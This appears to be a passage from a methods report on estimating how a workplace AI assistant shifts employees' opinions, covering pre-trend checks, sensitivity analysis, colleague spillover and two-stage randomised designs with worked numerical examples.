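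Surveys that ask broader questions usually compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), 75% of users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40% of non-users. The researchers say using AI may have made people optimistic, or optimists may have been quicker to adopt it. *What is Work For?* (2026) links exposure to AI at work with political views in four countries, but also relies on correlations in survey answers.

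Cost partly explains the gap. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) calls the logistical cost of randomising teams or offices extraordinary, and notes that the firms willing to do it tend to be large and well resourced. But once a firm has randomised, adding a few questions about a supplier or a public issue to its staff survey costs very little. A bigger obstacle may be that employers have no business reason to ask staff about their politics, and that staff could reasonably refuse to answer.

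### Checks when other explanations remain

A firm that can't randomise the assistant's content can still test some rival explanations, for example by asking about a placebo topic that the assistant never discusses. Suppose the assistant appears to raise ratings of the supplier by 0.06 SD and ratings of the staff canteen, the placebo topic, by 0.03 SD. Then the training, or a general improvement in mood, has probably made people more generous in all their answers.

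The control topic has to be one that the rival explanation would affect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* included pineapple on pizza as a control question with nothing at stake, which is useful for checking how a chatbot responds to different users. It would be less useful in a staff survey, because hardly anything that happens in an office would change people's answers. Even a question about the canteen would not detect the effect of the training day in the earlier example, which improved opinions of the supplier because the trainer used its catalogue but would leave ratings of the canteen unchanged. A finding of no change on the control topic can also be due to chance. If the standard error is 0.026 SD, a general shift of 0.03 SD would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

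Researchers can also test a false start date by pretending that each team got the assistant three months early and estimating its "effect" during those months, when it can't have had one. If managers chose the start dates, a difference between early and later teams suggests that the early teams were already changing before they got the assistant. Suppose the early teams' ratings were rising by 0.5 points a month relative to the others. The false effect over three months would be 1.5 points, which the test would detect only about a third of the time if the standard error were 1 point. If the trend continued, it would add 3 points to the apparent effect after six months of real access. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, warn that such tests may lack statistical power and that relying on them creates further statistical problems.

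According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, ten periods of data from before the start date are better than a few, partly because differences in trends have had more time to emerge. But no amount of earlier data can reveal the effect of a change introduced alongside the AI, such as training, because that change had not yet happened.

The firm needs an event diary that records the date of every training session, new manager, price change and lost shipment, and the teams each one affected. Whoever keeps the diary shouldn't see the survey results, or they may search harder for explanations when a team's ratings change. Calendar records can catch events that people forget, as the Copilot training sessions in Dillon and colleagues' data suggest. A diary can show that an event coincided with the assistant's introduction, but not how much the event changed opinions. Researchers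 should also be careful about adjusting for events that happened after a team started using the assistant. If the assistant helps an employee write better complaints and the supplier then improves its deliveries, the improvement is part of the assistant's effect, and adjusting for it would remove that part.

#### How large would the hidden difference have to be?

When managers chose the start dates, the comparison depends on assuming that early and late teams would otherwise have changed in parallel. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, allow for departures from parallel trends and ask how large they could be before the conclusion changes. In one version of their method, researchers find the largest departure before the start date, then assume that later departures are at most M times as large. Setting M to 0 assumes parallel trends, and setting it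 to 1 assumes that later departures are no larger than the largest earlier one.

Suppose the gap between early and late teams changed by at most 0.2 points in any month before the assistant arrived. With M at 1, the gap could have changed by up to 0.2 points in each later month for reasons unrelated to the assistant, or up to 1.2 points over six months. The table shows what this means for an estimated effect of 2 points, ignoring chance error.

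| M | Possible effect if the estimate comes after 1 month | Possible effect if it comes after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

If the estimated effect is 2 points after one month, the true effect could be zero only if M were at least 10, but for the same estimate after six months, an M of about 1.7 is enough. Slow influence is therefore especially hard to establish without a lottery, because other slow changes have just as long to accumulate.

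Chance error makes the real intervals wider. Noisy data make Rambachan and Roth's method harder to satisfy, but they make a test of false start dates easier to pass. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that Rambachan and Roth's intervals tend to grow when researchers are less certain how the groups differed beforehand.

In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, the estimated average effect on daily comments is distinguishable from zero only if M is 0.30 or less, and the effect on the number of people commenting only if M is 0.50 or less. A later departure about a third as large as the worst earlier one would be enough to put the first result in doubt.

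If the gap was already growing steadily, a different version of the method fits better. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes this version, which extends the earlier trend in a straight line and allows limited deviations from it. If the early teams were gaining 0.1 points a month on the others, the line predicts a gain of 0.6 points over six months without the assistant, which leaves 1.4 of the 2 points that the earlier trend doesn't explain. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can give each earlier period its own weight, since they may have reason to trust some months more than others, for instance if two teams merged in March.

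All these versions use past data to estimate how large a hidden difference might be. That is reasonable for a gradual change in how teams get on with the supplier. It doesn't work for a training day first held in the week the assistant arrived, because the earlier data don't show how far such a day can move opinions.

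## Influence that passes between colleagues

In an office, the assistant probably also affects employees who don't have it, although the comparisons so far have mostly assumed that it doesn't. Researchers call this a spillover, meaning an effect on people who were not given the treatment. The purchasing employee may tell a colleague over lunch that the supplier has improved, read out the assistant's summary at a meeting, or send round a comparison of suppliers that it drafted. If several people start every discussion with prices because their assistants do, price may become the first thing the whole team asks about.

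In Herdağdelen and colleagues' covert experiment, most specialists repeated the AI agent's arguments but few mentioned the agent. A colleague who hears such an argument at a meeting will probably take it for the speaker's own judgement.

Use of AI also spreads between colleagues. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how people learn to use AI at work, found that they often exchanged tools and tips in casual conversation, and that some teams talked in their weekly meetings about what they used AI for. An employee in the control group could start using a chatbot this way.

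It is less clear whether AI increases or reduces conversation between colleagues. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), 248 knowledge workers judged short descriptions of work situations and were less inclined to ask a colleague for help when the work involved AI. If people behave this way in practice, fewer conversations will pass on the assistant's influence. However, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates that researchers who wrote with AI had about 17% more co-authors in 2025 than similar researchers in a comparison group. These researchers chose to use AI, so AI may not explain the difference, and writing a paper together is different from asking a colleague for help.

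### From a chatbot to a conversation with a person

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot changes how people talk to someone else afterwards. They had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot, built on GPT-3.5, always agreed with the student, always disagreed, or gave arguments for both sides. The students then discussed the question in a text chat for about ten minutes with a research assistant, who they believed was another participant. The research assistant followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards a consensus.

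The disagreeing chatbot changed the most opinions. Of its 27 users, 16 changed their stated position, compared with 9 of 29 who talked to the balanced chatbot. But the agreeable chatbot seems to have affected how people talked. Its users expressed agreement in 49% of their later exchanges with the research assistant, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the disagreeing one. Only the difference between the agreeable and disagreeing chatbots was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

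Even that result may not hold, because the test treated 502 exchanges from only 83 people as independent. If exchanges by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 502 would provide about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the difference would no longer be significant.

Song and colleagues also could not measure whether the students changed anyone else's mind, because the research assistant was following a script. Students who used the agreeable chatbot agreed more often with a person who was arguing against them. An assistant that always agrees with the purchasing employee might therefore make it easier for her colleagues to persuade her, instead of helping her to spread its views.

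### How spillover changes an estimate

Suppose a firm gives the assistant to a random half of each team. After six months, users rate the supplier 0.05 SD higher than they would have if nobody had the assistant. Their colleagues without it have heard some of the same arguments from them, and rate the supplier 0.02 SD higher. Comparing users with non-users in the same team gives

0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 SD,

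which understates the shift among users by 40%. A trial also needs about 2.8 times as many people to detect 0.03 SD as it would to detect 0.05.

Spillover in the opposite direction makes the estimate too large. If colleagues get tired of hearing the supplier praised and rate it 0.02 SD lower, the comparison gives 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 SD, which overstates the shift among users by 40%. This can also happen without any persuasion, for example if the assistant helps its users book the supplier's few express deliveries and everyone else waits longer. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, describe a similar problem with job training. If the number of jobs is fixed, training only moves jobs from untrained to trained people, but comparing the two groups makes it look as if the programme created jobs.

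Shared decisions can hide an assistant's effect completely. If a team chooses its supplier together, users and non-users make the same choice, so the difference between them is zero even if the assistant changed the decision. Researchers can detect such an effect only by comparing whole teams.

### Drawing the share first, then the people

Two-stage randomisation lets researchers measure spillover directly. First, a lottery decides what share of each team will get the assistant, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. A second lottery decides which members get it. The first lottery is necessary because teams where many people choose to use AI probably differ from other teams in many ways.

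*Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) works out what such a trial can estimate. Its example is infectious disease, where one person's risk depends on how many others are vaccinated. The shifts below are invented and are relative to teams in which nobody has the assistant.

| Share of team with the assistant | Shift among users | Shift among colleagues without it | Average shift in the team |
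|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.04 SD | 0.01 SD | 0.018 SD |
| 50% | 0.05 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.035 SD |
| 75% | 0.06 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.053 SD |

Four comparisons give four different effects. The sizes below are for teams in which half the members have the assistant.

| Effect | Who is compared | Size | Teams of 50 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users with non-users in the same team | 0.03 SD | 980 |
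| Indirect (spillover) | Non-users with people in the 0% teams | 0.02 SD | 2,790 |
| Total | Users with people in the 0% teams | 0.05 SD | 450 |
| Overall | Everyone in the 50% teams with everyone in the 0% teams | 0.035 SD | 730 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Baird and colleagues use "total causal effect" for a different quantity, which Hudgens and Halloran call the overall effect.

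The direct effect measures what difference it makes to give the assistant to one person instead of another in the same team, but a firm that plans to give it to everyone needs to know how far opinion would move when the whole team has it. In the example, a user shifts by 0.03 SD when hardly anyone else in the team has the assistant, and by another 0.01 SD for every extra quarter of the team that gets it. If this pattern continued, users would shift by 0.07 SD once everyone had it, more than twice the direct effect. The firm could check this by adding some teams where every member gets the assistant.

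In very small teams, the direct effect can have the wrong sign. *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) shows that this can happen under some forms of randomisation when an outcome passes from person to person. Suppose one member of each pair of colleagues gets the assistant. It shifts her own opinion by 0.01 SD, but the memos it writes for her shift her colleague's by 0.03 SD. The direct effect is then 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02 SD, although the assistant moved both people upwards. This happens because only the non-user has a colleague with the assistant. In a team of 50 with 25 users, a user has 24 colleagues with the assistant and a non-user has 25, so the imbalance hardly matters.

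### What the design costs

The last column of the table gives the total number of teams in the trial, a quarter of them at each share. The numbers are based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between people's first and last answers, and of 0.02 between teammates' last answers after adjusting for their first. The purchasing firm has 40 teams, ten at each share, so it could reliably detect a spillover in the 50% teams only if it were about 0.17 SD or larger, more than eight times the spillover in the example.

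The direct effect is easier to estimate because it compares colleagues within the same team, so events that affect the whole team cancel out. Researchers can also combine the 25%, 50% and 75% teams, which reduces the number of teams needed from 980 to about 390. The other three effects depend on differences between teams, so their estimates lose precision, as usual when whole teams are randomised.

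Testing fewer shares lets the firm detect a smaller spillover with the same number of teams. If it only wants to know whether there is any spillover, it could leave 18 of its 40 teams without the assistant and give the assistant to half the members of the other 22, which is close to the best split according to the formulas of Baird and colleagues. It could then detect a spillover of about 0.12 SD, but it would not learn whether spillover grows as more people get the assistant.

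Baird and colleagues calculate how much precision researchers lose to gain this extra knowledge in a trial with 100 groups of ten people and a correlation of 0.1 within groups.

| Design | Standard error of the average effect on treated people | Extra groups needed to match the first design |
|---|---|---|
| Half the groups fully treated, half untreated | 0.087 SD | – |
| 45% of groups untreated, half the members treated in the rest | 0.097 SD | 24% |
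| Equal numbers of groups at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | 0.113 SD | 69% |

The first design can't measure spillover on untreated people at all, because nobody in a treated group goes without.

The share of people given the assistant also has to be measured across the whole office, including those who never entered the lottery. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80% of those sampled, so only 20% of all households got the offer. Similarly, if 20 people in a team of 50 volunteer for a trial and half of them get the assistant, the true share is 20% of the team. A researcher who recorded it as 50% would conclude that spillover was weak even when half a team used AI.

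Dillon and colleagues' trial of Copilot was in this position. Half the volunteers got the tool, but firms could buy only 300 licences each, and the median worker had one close colleague with access, or 11.9% of the team. Dillon and colleagues found few substantive differences between workers with more such colleagues and those with fewer. In the invented example, a share of 11.9% would shift non-users by only about 0.005 SD, so spillover probably did little to distort a trial like this. Because so few close colleagues had access, the trial also provides little evidence about an office in which nearly everyone has the tool.

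### When influence crosses team boundaries

Two-stage randomisation relies on influence staying within teams. If employees in the 0% teams hear about the supplier from friends in other departments and shift by 0.01 SD, the estimated spillover in the 50% teams falls from 0.02 to 0.01 SD, and the estimated total effect falls from 0.05 to 0.04 SD. The estimated direct effect stays at 0.03 SD because its calculation doesn't use the 0% teams.

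Baird and colleagues point out that researchers can test this assumption. In an office, they could use records of who emailed and met whom before the rollout, without reading the messages. Employees with many contacts in other teams may differ from those with few, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. But the lottery decided which of those contacts got the assistant. Researchers can therefore take people in the 0% teams who have, say, ten outside contacts, and compare those for whom six of the ten got the assistant to those for whom only two did. If the first group rates the supplier higher, influence is probably crossing between teams. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a study in a firm with ten such teams could detect only a large effect.

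The records should date from before the rollout because the assistant may change whom people talk to. If employees who come to like the supplier start meeting others who like it, later records would show a link between contacts and opinions even if nothing the contacts said had changed anyone's mind.

If a lot of influence crosses between teams, researchers can analyse the whole network instead. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) extends Hudgens and Halloran's framework to do this and applies it to an experiment on how effects on participants might spread to their peers. In an office, researchers could compare employees who know at least one user of the assistant with employees who know none. Sociable people are more likely to know a user. If a quarter of the staff get the assistant by lottery, someone with two contacts has a 44% chance of knowing a user,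 and someone with ten has a 94% chance. Researchers have to correct for this by giving more weight to people whose situation was unlikely, such as someone who has ten contacts but knows no users.

A second assumption is that only the share of users in a team matters, regardless of who they are. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) uses a strict version to calculate how uncertain the estimates are. Baird and colleagues need it to hold only on average, which is more realistic. A manager whose memos everybody reads will influence colleagues more than a new recruit will. With ten teams at each share, the lottery could easily give the assistant to seven managers at one share and three at another. The firm can prevent this by drawing lots for managers separately, so that the same number get the assistant at each share.

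### Teams that hear about it before they start

Spillover between teams is especially damaging in a staggered rollout, because the teams still waiting have more and more colleagues who use the assistant. Suppose the assistant shifts the first group's opinions by 0.05 SD in its first month and no further. A quarter of the firm has access in February, half in March and three quarters in April, and the waiting teams' opinions shift a little further each month through contact with these colleagues.

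| | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the first group | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Shift in teams still waiting | 0.01 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Estimated effect | 0.04 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.02 SD |

The estimate halves in two months, as if people were getting used to the assistant, although its effect on them hasn't changed. Spillover can also hide slow influence. If the first group's shift grew from 0.03 SD in February to 0.04 in March and 0.05 in April, the estimate would be 0.02 SD every month, and the researchers would conclude that the influence wasn't building up. The newer methods for staggered rollouts don't solve this, because they also rely on the waiting teams for comparison.

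Comparing teams by how long they have had access has the same problem. By May, the last group has had access to the assistant for one month, but its members have been hearing their colleagues' versions of its answers since February. The difference between the first and last groups will therefore understate how much the effect grew.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using the communication records to find teams that work closely together and giving them the same start date. A holdout group at a site that has little contact with the rest of the firm would help more, provided the site was chosen by lottery. Both solutions leave fewer separate units to randomise, so the estimate is less biased but also less precise.
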